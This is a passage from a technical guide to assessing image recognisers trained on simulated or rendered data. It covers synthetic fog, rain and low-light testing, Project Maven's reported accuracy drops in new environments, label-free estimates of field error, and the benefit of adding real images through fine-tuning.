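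The formula also reduces noise below the level a real camera would add. If the clear photograph has noise of about 2 grey levels, the truck's contrast of 80 is 40 times the noise. At 100 m, the formula shrinks both the contrast and the noise to 13.5% of their original values, so the ratio stays at 40, apart from rounding. A real camera in fog would still add about 2 levels of noise to a contrast of 11, which gives a ratio between 5 and 6. Synthetic fog of this kind can therefore look thick to a person while leaving the network much more usable detail than real fog would.

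Fog that looked more realistic did not necessarily make better training data either. Mohamed and Huang showed pairs of foggy images to 22 people, who judged the Clear2Fog image more realistic than the Multifog KITTI one 93% of the time. The researchers then pre-trained detectors on each kind of fog, using the same distance estimates for both, and fine-tuned them on real fog. The detectors pre-trained on Multifog KITTI fog had the highest average score, 0.279 against 0.272 for the better Clear2Fog version, but this difference was well within the variation between runs.

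### Rain

Simulated rain often consists mainly of streaks, whose length depends on the camera as well as the weather. A drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it falls 11 cm during an exposure of 1/60 of a second. If the drop is 2 m from the camera, and a metre at that distance spans 500 pixels in the image, it leaves a faint line about 54 pixels long and one pixel wide. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the line is only three pixels long. Long streaks add edges that don't belong to any object, and they can break up the outline of a small object.

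Water drops on the lens are too close to be in focus, so each one smears or displaces the part of the scene behind it. A drop can stay in place for many frames, so the recogniser may miss the same person throughout a clip. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the US military's Project Maven, told The Wire China that even a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on vessels with only one camera, but she gave no figure for how often this happens. To measure the effect, a tester can mount two identical cameras side by side in the rain, keep one lens dry and compare the recogniser's results from the two.

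Wet ground acts as a mirror. If a detector's box around a person 100 pixels tall also includes 60 pixels of reflection, its overlap with the correct box (intersection over union) is only 62%. The detection counts as correct at a 50% threshold but not at 75%. A bright reflection can also cause a false detection, and reflected headlights can hide road markings or the legs of someone crossing.

Rain lowers contrast. Over long distances it acts like thin fog, and at close range it darkens asphalt, soil and clothing. A person in a grey coat who stands out against dry, pale concrete may be nearly invisible once the concrete is wet, even from 10 m away. Koschmieder's law predicts almost no contrast loss at that distance, so a simulation that adds only streaks and haze will not reproduce this effect.

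ACDC, a public set of real driving images, covers rain, fog, snow and night, and pairs its images with views of roughly the same places in good conditions. AODRaw, a set of unprocessed camera images, also includes rain, fog and low light. A single score for "rain" may combine drizzle seen through a clean lens with a downpour seen through a wet one. The tester should record the rainfall rate, the exposure time and the state of the lens for each clip, and report wet-lens results separately.

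### Darkness

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects electrons released by incoming light. Light arrives at random, so if a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, the number varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √*N*. This is photon noise. The electronics add read noise, *r*, which is about the same however bright the scene is. The contrast between a person and the background, measured against the noise in one pixel, is roughly

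$$C = \frac{|N_{\text{person}} - N_{\text{background}}|}{\sqrt{N_{\text{person}} + r^2}}$$

Suppose a person's coat gives 1,000 electrons per pixel, the background gives 800 and the read noise is 3. Then *C* is 6.3, and the coat is visible in every pixel. With a hundredth of the light, the coat gives 10 electrons and the background 8, and *C* falls to 0.46. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels raises *C* to 4.6, but a distant person may cover only four pixels, which raises it to just 0.9, so darkness harms detection most when people appear small in the image.

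Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, used this physics to test a person detector at many light levels. They started with AODRaw's RAW images, which hold the sensor's values before the camera turns them into a picture. For each image, they calculated the number of electrons in every pixel, reduced the light, added the noise expected at the new level and converted the result back into sensor values. They did this with 500 brightly lit people, so the same people appeared at the same size at every light level.

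They ran the test with the camera's gain unchanged and again with the gain raised to compensate for the lost light. The gain is the factor by which the camera multiplies its measurements.

| Average electrons per pixel on the person | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Raising the gain restored most of the score, even though it multiplies the noise along with the signal and so can't recover lost information. With the gain unchanged, the main problem was apparently that the images were darker than any the detector had learned from, and noise accounted for the smaller loss in the right-hand column. An assessor should therefore ask whether the operational camera adjusts its gain automatically, and over what range.

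The failure had not been visible in the real images alone. When Pais and colleagues divided them into ten brightness bands, mAP stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 with no clear decline. But the darkest band spanned 3 to 34 electrons, because there were too few people imaged at very low brightness to divide it further. The real camera's settings had also varied with the light.

Pais and colleagues also checked whether the detector responded alike to real and simulated darkness. They took 500 people photographed in normal light and paired each with a person of similar size photographed in low light. They then darkened the first image of each pair to match the brightness and gain of the second. They repeated this three times with different people and compared the scores on the real and the simulated dark images:

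| Measure | Darkened without added noise | Darkened with added noise | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| AP at 50% overlap | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| AP at 70% overlap | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |
| AP at 80% overlap | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |

Adding the right noise brought mAP closer to its value on real images, and on most measures the remaining difference was within the error bars. Pais and colleagues note an exception at 80% overlap, where the detector's AP was higher on simulated darkness than on real darkness. By their printed figures, the same is true at 70%. The detector may have responded to some difference between the two kinds of image. They also suggest that annotators may be drawing less accurate boxes on dark photographs, while the simulated images keep the accurate boxes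 drawn on well-lit images.

Overlapping error bars from three repetitions don't prove that the two kinds of darkness are equivalent. The method also changes only the amount of light, so a darkened daytime photograph still has daytime shadows and exposure, and it has no headlights.

At night, cameras often use longer exposures, which cause motion blur. If a one-metre object 10 m away spans 100 pixels, and the car or drone carrying the camera turns at 20 degrees per second, a 1/30-second exposure smears the whole scene by about 12 pixels. A 1/500-second exposure smears it by less than one pixel. Blur can erase a person who appears small in the image and stretch the outline of one who appears larger. The recogniser needs to be tested on real clips from a moving camera, because a tripod removes most of the blur.

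Headlights cause different errors. Pixels that receive too much light all record the same maximum value, so they lose detail. Light scattered inside the lens reduces contrast in the surrounding area, and the camera may shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else. A pedestrian standing in front of an oncoming car can become a thin silhouette or vanish. Average brightness doesn't reveal this danger, since the image as a whole may be fairly bright, so the tester needs to record the position of the lights relative to the person.

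An LWIR camera doesn't need light, and headlights barely affect it, but it does need thermal contrast. The outside of a well-insulated coat can be almost as cold as the ground, and around dawn and dusk the temperatures of objects and background can cross, briefly making a rock indistinguishable from the soil. Rain cools surfaces and evens out their temperatures. Thick fog absorbs and scatters LWIR, although thin haze affects it less than it affects visible light. Ordinary glass blocks LWIR, so the camera won't work behind a windscreen. A thermal recogniser therefore needs its own tests in wet weather and at different hours of the day, even if it performs well at midnight.

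### Rain at night and other combinations

Testing each condition separately can miss failures that happen only when two occur together. In the earlier example, a coat gives 1,000 electrons per pixel against a background of 800, with a contrast-to-noise ratio of 6.3. The ratio falls to 1.9 at dusk, with a tenth of the light, and to 2.3 in daytime fog that lets through 37% of the coat's light, assuming the fog makes up for the lost brightness. At dusk in the same fog, it falls to 0.7. A recogniser that needs a ratio of at least 1 would pass the separate tests for dusk and fog but fail when both occur.

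Lamps make rain and fog harder to simulate at night, and a tester can't reproduce their effects by darkening a photograph of daytime rain. Koschmieder's law with a constant *A* assumes that the fog is equally bright everywhere, which is reasonable under a daytime sky. At night, headlights light up the fog or rain in front of the car, and each street lamp has its own halo. A wet road also reflects a car's headlights forwards, away from the driver, so the road looks darker to the car's own camera, while the reflections of oncoming headlights form long bright bands.

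The two 2026 studies don't measure these interactions. Mohamed and Huang used only daytime scenes, and although AODRaw includes bad weather, Pais and colleagues broke down their results only by brightness and size. A developer who claims a system works in rain at night should therefore be able to show real clips of rain at night. Separate scores for "rain" and "night" aren't enough for a road-safety system, which will certainly be used in both at once.

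### Cluttered scenes

In a crowd, a detector can recognise two people and still report only one. Suppose two pedestrians each fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with one box 12 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes overlap by 54%, measured as intersection over union. A detector that deletes any box overlapping a higher-scoring one by more than 50% will remove the second person. Raising this limit keeps both boxes but may also leave two boxes on one person elsewhere. The tester should measure recall separately for people whose boxes overlap.

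The effect of partial occlusion depends on which parts of an object are hidden, not just on the percentage. If a recogniser has learned to find people mainly by their head and shoulders, a wall that covers the legs will do little harm, but an umbrella may cause it to miss the person. A simple test is to film the same volunteer behind a board that covers first the lower half of the body and then the upper half, at the same distance and in the same light.

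Size has a large effect even without occlusion. On the real AODRaw images, Pais and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.11 for people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels, 0.36 for the next size up and 0.57 for the largest. For the smallest group, AP was 0.39 at 50% overlap but 0.02 at 75%, so the detector often found these people but rarely placed the box accurately. These figures include only boxes that scored at least 0.5, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary AP values. People who appear small also tend to be further away and may be hidden more often, so size may not explain the whole difference.

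A box of 14,500 pixels could hold a standing person about 200 pixels tall and 70 pixels wide. From a rescue drone with a ground resolution of 2 cm per pixel, someone lying on open ground fills a box of only about 90 by 25 pixels, or 2,250 pixels. At twice the flying height, the box shrinks to about 560 pixels. Every person in such a search would therefore fall into the lowest size group of the AODRaw test, even though their boxes differ greatly in size. A mountain rescue service would need to divide its own results more finely, for example by flying height, and use a lenient overlap threshold.

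Background shortcuts are a particular risk in natural scenes, where a recogniser trained mostly on people standing on paths may miss someone lying in heather. To test for this, the tester can film one volunteer, in the same clothes and posture, on a path, on grass, among rocks and at the edge of a wood. This separates the effect of the background from differences between people much better than filming a different volunteer in each place.

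The tester should record the false alarm rate separately for each kind of object that the recogniser might mistake for a person, such as tree stumps or abandoned rucksacks, because one common kind can cause most of the false alarms in a particular valley. If the recogniser raises no false alarms on 60 independent tree stumps, the upper limit of its false alarm rate for stumps is about 5%. A search for one missing person on a hillside with a thousand stumps could still produce dozens of false alarms at that rate.

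### What the Maven figures show

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, is a well-known case of a recogniser losing accuracy in new environments. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that desert scenes were overrepresented in the training data and that Maven's success rate fell in other settings.

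The summary omits the number and type of images, the weather, the false alarm rate, and whether Maven and the analysts saw the same images. "Correctly identified" could mean recall, or naming an object correctly once someone had pointed it out. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may come from a later, better test, but without a description of the test, nobody outside the programme can judge how fair the comparison was.

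*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. This figure can't be combined with the 60%, which comes from a different time and probably from different models and images.

Manson told The Wire China that the accuracy of models that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in early 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one without its turret. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the models retrained.

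The fall in performance in Ukraine may not be due to snow alone, because the vehicles and the landscape changed too. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". To isolate the effect of snow, the team would have needed images of the same kinds of vehicle in the same region with and without it.

None of these figures isolates the effect of synthetic training either. The accounts describe models trained on real footage, much of it from the Middle East, and don't mention rendered images. They are field evidence that real training data from the wrong environment can also leave a large gap, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how much worse a recogniser trained on renderings would have done.

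### When simulated weather can replace a field test

Testers can't control when fog occurs, so simulated conditions are an obvious substitute. Some evidence supports their use. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe work by Van Breugel and colleagues, who used generative models to make test images for groups and conditions with few real examples. This approach gave better estimates of performance than the limited real test images alone. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite a study in which simulated environments reproduced many of the trends found in real tests of object detectors.

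Whether that is good enough depends on what the tester wants to know. A rough simulation may be enough to show whether a detector is sensitive to blur. Choosing between two detectors requires a simulation that ranks them in the same order as real images would. The synthetic fog in the Waymo experiment did not do this when comparing training on clear-weather images with training on foggy ones. To support a claim such as "recall is at least 80% in fog", the recall measured in simulation has to be close to the recall on real images.

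A tester can check this with matched images. A fixed camera films volunteers at marked positions on a clear day and again in fog, with the same clothes, postures and camera settings. A visibility meter, or a row of boards at known distances, shows how thick the real fog is. The tester then adds simulated fog of the same thickness to the clear images and runs the frozen recogniser, at its operational threshold, on both foggy sets. Suppose the results for 200 independent pairs are as follows:

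| | Found in simulated fog | Missed in simulated fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in real fog | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Missed in real fog | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Recall is 75% in simulated fog but only 60% in real fog, so the simulation is too easy. In 40 of the 200 pairs, the recogniser found the person only in simulated fog, and in 10 only in real fog. Chance alone would almost never produce so uneven a split if the simulation were as hard as real fog. Even if recall had been equal, many disagreements within pairs would mean that the simulation can't show which people the recogniser will miss. Pais and colleagues could only compare averages, because their real dark images showed different people from their simulated ones.

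The tester should do the same for false alarms, using pairs of images without people. A simulation can match real recall and still produce too few false alarms, for example if it leaves out wet rocks that shine like a reflective jacket. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and should set aside data from some foggy days and not use it to adjust the simulation.

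If the simulation passes, it can fill gaps between conditions the tester has checked on real images. A fog simulation that agrees with reality at visibilities of 50, 150 and 300 m is probably adequate at 100 and 200 m with the same camera in the same kind of terrain. The agreement is weak evidence about a visibility of 20 m, fog at night or another camera, so a good simulated score in those cases doesn't justify a claim about field performance. A bad score is a reason to investigate, although it can also be misleading. In the low-light study, for example, the detector found nobody in the darkest images when the gain stayed fixed, but a camera that raises its gain would avoid much of that failure.

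## Estimating the gap when field images have no labels

A rescue drone can record 20,000 thermal images in a few days, but marking every person in them may take weeks. Without those labels, the mountain rescue service can't calculate recall or precision, but it can measure how much the images differ from the developer's renderings and check the recogniser's output for signs of errors.

### Training a domain classifier

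The service already knows whether each image came from the renderer or the drone. It can therefore train a second model to tell the two sources apart, as Blanford and Williams did with sonar images, and then test it on equal numbers of new images from both. Such a model is called a domain classifier. Let *e* be the share of test images that it assigns to the wrong source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, turned the error into a distance, now usually called the proxy A-distance:

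$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2e)$$

If *e* is 5%, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. An error of 25% gives a distance of 1, and an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0.

The test images should come from different flights and rendered scenes than the training images, or the classifier can memorise particular hillsides. The rendered and field images should also have similar content if the service wants to assess rendering quality. If all the renderings show daytime and half the field images show night, a large distance may reflect only the difference in time of day.

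A weak classifier may miss differences that a better one would find, which makes the distance too small. *Analysis of Representations* used linear classifiers, which separate the sources with a weighted sum of features. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable, so the researchers approximated it, and they warn that the resulting distance does not give a valid upper limit on the field error.

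Their own experiment shows why a small distance isn't enough. They trained a program to label the grammatical role of words in financial news and then tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796 and the program mislabelled 25% of the biomedical words. Randomly mixing the features cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56%, because the mixing also destroyed information that the program needed. A method that looked for features behaving similarly in both kinds of text achieved a distance of 0.211 and an error of 22%. (The paper's prose says that random mixing did better than the original features, but its table shows the opposite.)

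### Fréchet and kernel inception distances

Two other common measures skip the domain classifier and compare features from an existing network. The network is normally Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday colour photographs. One of its last layers turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages of these numbers, and the way they vary together, in the rendered set *r* and the field set *f*:

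$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_f \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_f - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_f)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the list of averages, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the renderings, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the field images, the distance is (5 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 10.

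The kernel inception distance (KID) instead compares similarities within and between the sets, using Inception features. Liiv and colleagues used the same measure for thermal drone images, but with DINOv2 features. KID suits small samples better, because FID tends to be too high when a set contains only a few hundred images. FID values are therefore comparable only if they come from sets of the same size.

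Two image sets can differ even when the measured distance between them is zero. Suppose a feature measures engine heat. Half the rendered vehicles score 0 and half score 2, while the real ones follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The averages and standard deviations match, so FID is zero. KID with its usual cubic similarity function is also zero. An exact match is unlikely across 2,048 features, but a smaller version of the problem can easily occur.

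The choice of features usually matters more than the formula. Inception was trained to distinguish objects such as dogs, cups and cars in colour images, so its features may respond weakly to the heat pattern of a coat. Images are also normally resized to 299 pixels wide before Inception processes them. In a thermal frame 1,280 pixels wide, this shrinks a person 20 pixels across to fewer than five, and the distance then mostly reflects the hillside. Comparing small crops around people would help, but without labels the service can only crop where the recogniser detects someone, so the crops would leave out everyone it missed.

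### What the distance implies about the error

In a later paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the field error of a recogniser *f* that gives yes-or-no answers:

$$E_{\text{field}}(f) \le E_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

$E_{\text{train}}$ is the recogniser's error on the training distribution, which the service can measure because renderings come with labels.

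Any two models of the same type as the recogniser disagree on some share of the rendered images and some share of the field images. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference between those two shares that any such pair can produce. Calculating *d* requires no labels, but finding the pair with the largest difference is hard in practice. If the service estimates *d* from a sample, the full formula adds a term that shrinks as the number of images grows.

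The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on renderings and error on field images that a single model could reach.

The proof compares *f* with the best single model, *g*. On field images, *f* can be wrong only where *g* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on field images is at most ½*d* higher than on renderings. On renderings, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding ½*d*, the error of *g* on field images, and the errors of both models on renderings gives the right-hand side of the formula.

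Suppose the recogniser's error on renderings is 2%, and a domain classifier of the same type has an error of 5%, giving a proxy distance of 1.8. The divergence in the theorem is normally at least that large, because it allows for pairs of models as well as single ones. The limit on field error is therefore at least 2% + 1.8/2 + λ, or 92% + λ. A limit this high is of no practical use, but it doesn't mean that the recogniser is bad. The theorem covers the most harmful difference that could exist between the two sets, and the actual difference may be harmless.

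The service can't measure λ without labels, because part of it is an error on field images. If both sets show only the six-wheeled truck with a canvas cover, λ depends on who operates the real trucks. If the army does, the label "military truck" is correct in both sets, and λ can be zero. If timber hauliers do, any model that is right about the renderings is wrong about the field images, and λ is 100%, although the pixels are the same in both cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that a recogniser may not transfer even when the divergence is zero. This also limits training methods that try to make the two sources indistinguishable, such as the one in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014). *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that making them indistinguishable can even increase the field error.

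### When the distance and the error disagree

Two sets of images can be easy to tell apart even though the recogniser works equally well on both. Suppose every field image is 20 grey levels brighter than the matching rendering but otherwise identical, while average brightness within each set varies by only a few levels. A domain classifier can use the brightness to identify the source every time, so the distance is 2. The edge filter from the earlier truck example is unaffected, because 3 × (110 − 30) is still 240. If all the filters in the first layer cancel constant brightness like this, the later layers receive the same input from both sets, so recall and precision don't change. The noise that distinguished Krump and Stütz's renderings from real images, but had little to do with their detector's errors, is a real example of a mostly harmless difference.

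The opposite case, where the distance is small but the recogniser fails on real images, is more dangerous. Suppose the rendered hillsides are indistinguishable from real ones, and 2% of the images in each set contain a person. The rendered people are warm, but the real ones wear insulated coats that are almost as cold as the ground. The recogniser finds every rendered person and misses every real one. An ideal domain classifier can tell rendered from real only in the 2% of images that contain people and has to guess on the rest, so its error is 49% and the distance is only 0.04.

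Ben-David and colleagues' theorem still holds here. The recogniser classifies every empty hillside correctly, so its error over all field images is only 0.02, half of 0.04, even though its recall is zero.

People can be misled in the same way when they compare images by eye. *Combining SAR Simulators* notes that its simulated radar images are hard to distinguish visually from measured ones because the ground clutter and sensor noise match closely. The remaining differences are in the echoes from the vehicle, which the recogniser needs.

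### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The service can estimate accuracy from the recogniser's confidence instead of comparing images. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, so an average of 0.93 gives an estimated accuracy of 93%. This works only if the recogniser is well calibrated on field images, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, which makes the estimate too high.

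Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates field error using a single confidence threshold. Suppose a recogniser gets 50 of 1,000 held-out renderings wrong. The threshold is the confidence level that exactly 50 of those renderings fall below, for example 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 field images fall below 0.62, the estimated field error is 18%. The method assumes that the number of images below the threshold will still match the number of errors in the field. It doesn't require the least confident answers to be the wrong ones.

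A recogniser trained on renderings can easily break that assumption. If it has learned that bright shapes are people, it will report a sunlit boulder as a person with high confidence, and the error won't count towards the estimate. A very low error on renderings can also make the threshold unstable. With three errors in 3,000 images, the threshold depends on the three least confident answers, and a different sample of renderings could move it considerably.

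Confidence can also be used to estimate recall, but for rare objects the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in confidence. Suppose the recogniser reports 10 windows with a confidence of 0.8 each and rejects 10,000 others, giving each a 0.02% chance of containing a person. On average, it would find eight people and miss two, so the estimated recall is 80%. If the true chance in the rejected windows is 0.1%, a difference too small to notice by looking at individual images, it would miss ten people on average, and recall would be only 44%.

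In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by correcting confidence separately for each class. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction for all classes can make confidence on the rare ones less accurate. Their tool, MOVAL, estimates recall and precision as well as accuracy. They report that it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. However, MOVAL sets its corrections using labelled images from the training domain, which would normally be more renderings if the recogniser was trained on renderings.

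### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach is to compare several recognisers trained on the same task. If two of them give different answers for an image, at least one must be wrong, even if the correct label is unknown.

Baek and colleagues described a method called "agreement-on-the-line" in 2022. In many classification tests, models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, and plotting the two accuracies for many models gave roughly a straight line. When this happened, the rates at which pairs of models agreed on the two sets of images fell on nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so it can be used to estimate where the line is.

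Suppose pairs of recognisers that agree on 90% of renderings agree on 75% of field images, and pairs that agree on 96% of renderings agree on 84% of field images. On the line through these two points, a recogniser that is 94% accurate on renderings should be about 81% accurate in the field. (The actual method uses more pairs and first rescales the percentages so that the points lie closer to a straight line.)

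If models agree because they make the same mistake, an estimate based on their agreement will be too optimistic. For example, ten networks trained on renderings with the same overly strong lamp may all miss the same person in the shade. Using different types of network helps only if they don't all learn the same shortcut, so it would be better to train some of them on images from another renderer or on real images.

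### What newer tests found

Early tests of such methods on photograph classification showed that simple confidence measures could estimate accuracy effectively and that more disagreement often went with worse performance, according to *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025).

A recent test on radar was much less favourable. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used 71 hourly recordings of ships, buoys and sea clutter from the Chinese coast, made in seas of varying roughness. They trained each of eight detectors on a single recording of about a minute and estimated that detector's error on the other 70. To stop easy recordings from dominating the result, they grouped the tests by true error rate and gave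 every group equal weight.

When the detector only had to distinguish targets from clutter, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points and average thresholded confidence by 27. Both were most accurate when the detector was working well and severely underestimated the error when it was failing, so an alarm based on them would probably have missed those failures.

Zang and colleagues' own method was off by only 2 points, or 6 with five classes. It measures how far the detector's output is from the class proportions in the training data. If a tenth of the training examples were targets but the detector now reports targets almost everywhere, something is probably wrong. The method assumes that the true proportions haven't changed, which was reasonable for the same stretch of sea. It would fail badly for a rescue recogniser trained on renderings half of which contain people, then used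 on a real hillside where one window in a thousand contains a person. Even a perfect recogniser would appear to have an error of about 50%.

The service can draw a firmer conclusion if it knows the true proportions from another source. If a search area can contain people in at most 10 windows and the recogniser reports 300, at least 290 reports are false, whatever confidence scores it gives them. But a count of 10 wouldn't show that the reports are correct, since all 10 could be boulders.

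For detectors that draw boxes, Yoo and colleagues predicted mAP from the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector discards before giving its final answer. Many confident candidates around one spot suggest a correct detection. A low-confidence final box that closely matches its discarded neighbours suggests that the detector is repeatedly proposing boxes where there is no object. The researchers fitted a formula to these two signs using blurred, foggy, noisy and otherwise altered copies of labelled photographs, then tested it on photographs from collections they had left out.

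The typical error of the estimate, averaged over four detectors, was 4.6 points of mAP for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.2 and 6.6 for average thresholded confidence. This is a clear improvement, but 4.6 points is still a large error because mAP on the altered photographs only ranged from near 0 to about 40. For one detector, the estimate of AP50 was typically off by 10 points.

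*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a detector draws its boxes in the same places on several altered copies of an image. The paper reports over 90% congruence with F1 and two other scores that require labels, and the method can identify the scenes where a detector is weakest. But if the detector misses a person in every copy, there are no boxes to compare, and if it wrongly reports a boulder in every copy, the detection looks reliable. Methods based on boxes are therefore better at revealing unstable detections than consistent misses or false alarms.

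These results do not settle how well such estimates work for a recogniser trained on renderings, because Yoo and colleagues used detectors trained on real photographs, and Zang and colleagues tested changes in the sea between real recordings. Newer methods still need labels at some stage. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models but sets a threshold using labelled images from the training domain, because the combined predictions alone contain too many errors. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes methods that learn to predict accuracy from measures of how far the data have shifted, which requires examples with known accuracy. A developer who offers a label-free estimate for a recogniser trained on renderings should show that the method gave accurate estimates on labelled field images from several other sites.

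### Using the estimates

Distance is a sensible way to rank datasets, because only the order has to be right. If a developer offers three sets of renderings, the service can measure each set's distance to the same field images, using the same features and equal sample sizes, and try the closest set first. It should still check the choice on a few hundred labelled images, since the closest set isn't always the best, as the bird photographs in the thermal drone study showed.

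The estimates can also save labelling time. The service can first label the images on which several recognisers disagree and those that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as real, which are probably least like the renderings. It also needs to label a random sample, or it will overlook people whom all the recognisers miss. It can estimate how common errors are only from the random sample. If the recogniser is wrong on 80 of the 200 images with the most disagreement, its error rate on all images could be 40% or 2%.

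A sudden change in the distance, the confidence or the number of reports is a good reason to stop and investigate. The lack of a change is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as the radar test showed.

None of these methods can certify performance, because the same unlabelled images can have different correct labels. Suppose a low-resolution thermal camera records 100 warm shapes on a hillside, and the recogniser reports each as a person with a confidence of 0.95. The reports are all correct if the shapes are people and all false if they are sheep. The distance, the confidence and the agreement between models are identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them must be badly wrong in at least one.

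An assumption can rule out one of these cases, but only labels or some other knowledge of the hillside can show whether the assumption is true. In the theoretical framework that *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on, a learning algorithm can reject the new data if it can't certify that what it learned will transfer. A rescue service can likewise withhold approval until it has labels. If 300 independent labelled trials produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, a claim that 20,000 unlabelled images can't support.

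## Reducing the gap with better training data and adaptation

Labelled field images can improve a recogniser as well as test it, but the same images can't do both. An assessor should ask about real training images first, because the evidence that they help is the strongest and because developers use most other remedies to reduce the number of real images they need.

### Adding real images

Developers add real images by fine-tuning or mixing. In fine-tuning, the network trains on renderings first and then continues on real images, usually with smaller weight changes and sometimes with the early layers frozen. Mixing puts both kinds of image in each batch, the small group the network processes before updating its weights. With 12,000 renderings and 30 real images, only about 1 in 25 random batches of 16 would contain a real image, so developers normally draw the real ones more often. If real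 images make up half of every batch, the network trains on each one 400 times in one pass through the renderings and may memorise it.

In *UnrealEvent*, Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) tried fine-tuning on traffic scenes for event cameras. Each pixel of an event camera independently reports when the brightness changes by more than a set proportion, so the camera responds mainly to movement and edges. The researchers rendered streets at 300 frames per second in Unreal Engine, calculated the events from the differences between frames, and trained the detector YOLOv8 on the result. Their real images came from eTraM, a public set of traffic recordings.

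| Training images | Test images | Pedestrian AP50 | Vehicle AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | Rendered | 0.888 | 0.991 |
| Rendered | Real | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| Rendered, then 2,436 real | Real | 0.356 | 0.606 |

Fine-tuning raised the pedestrian score sixfold, which shows how much the real images added to the renderings. But a buyer deciding whether to pay for renderings needs to know how much the renderings add to the real images. Schoovaerts and colleagues tested this with a detector trained from scratch on the same amount of real data, which averaged 0.501 over the two classes. The fine-tuned detector in the table, with its early layers frozen, averaged 0.481, and a version with all layers fine-tuned averaged 0.496. Over three repetitions, the frozen-layer detector's shortfall was just large enough to count as a real disadvantage and the other's was well within chance, so the renderings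 brought no measurable benefit.

Schoovaerts and colleagues attribute the weak pedestrian score largely to using a single 3D figure for every pedestrian, compared with six vehicle models. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding figures. The published eTraM detector, trained only on real data, also did much worse on pedestrians (0.134) than on vehicles (0.314). Pedestrians are small and slow, so they trigger few events, and some of the difference would probably remain even with many more figures.

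### When the renderings help too

Renderings did help in an experiment with far fewer real images. In *Ship classification from overhead imagery using synthetic data and domain adaptation*, Ward, Harguess and Hilton (2019) trained two versions of a CNN to classify overhead images of ships as barges, cargo ships, container ships or tankers. One version trained only on real images of ships, while the other trained first on 200,000 images rendered in a game engine. Both started from weights trained on ImageNet.

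| Real images per class (including validation) | Accuracy, real only | Accuracy, rendered then real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 87% |
| 40 | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |
| 160 | 97% | 97% |

Adding the renderings raised the network's score by about 11 percentage points when there were two real images per class, but did not raise it when there were 160. Trained on the 200,000 renderings alone, the network scored about 59%, slightly better than when trained on two real images per class and much worse than when trained on ten.

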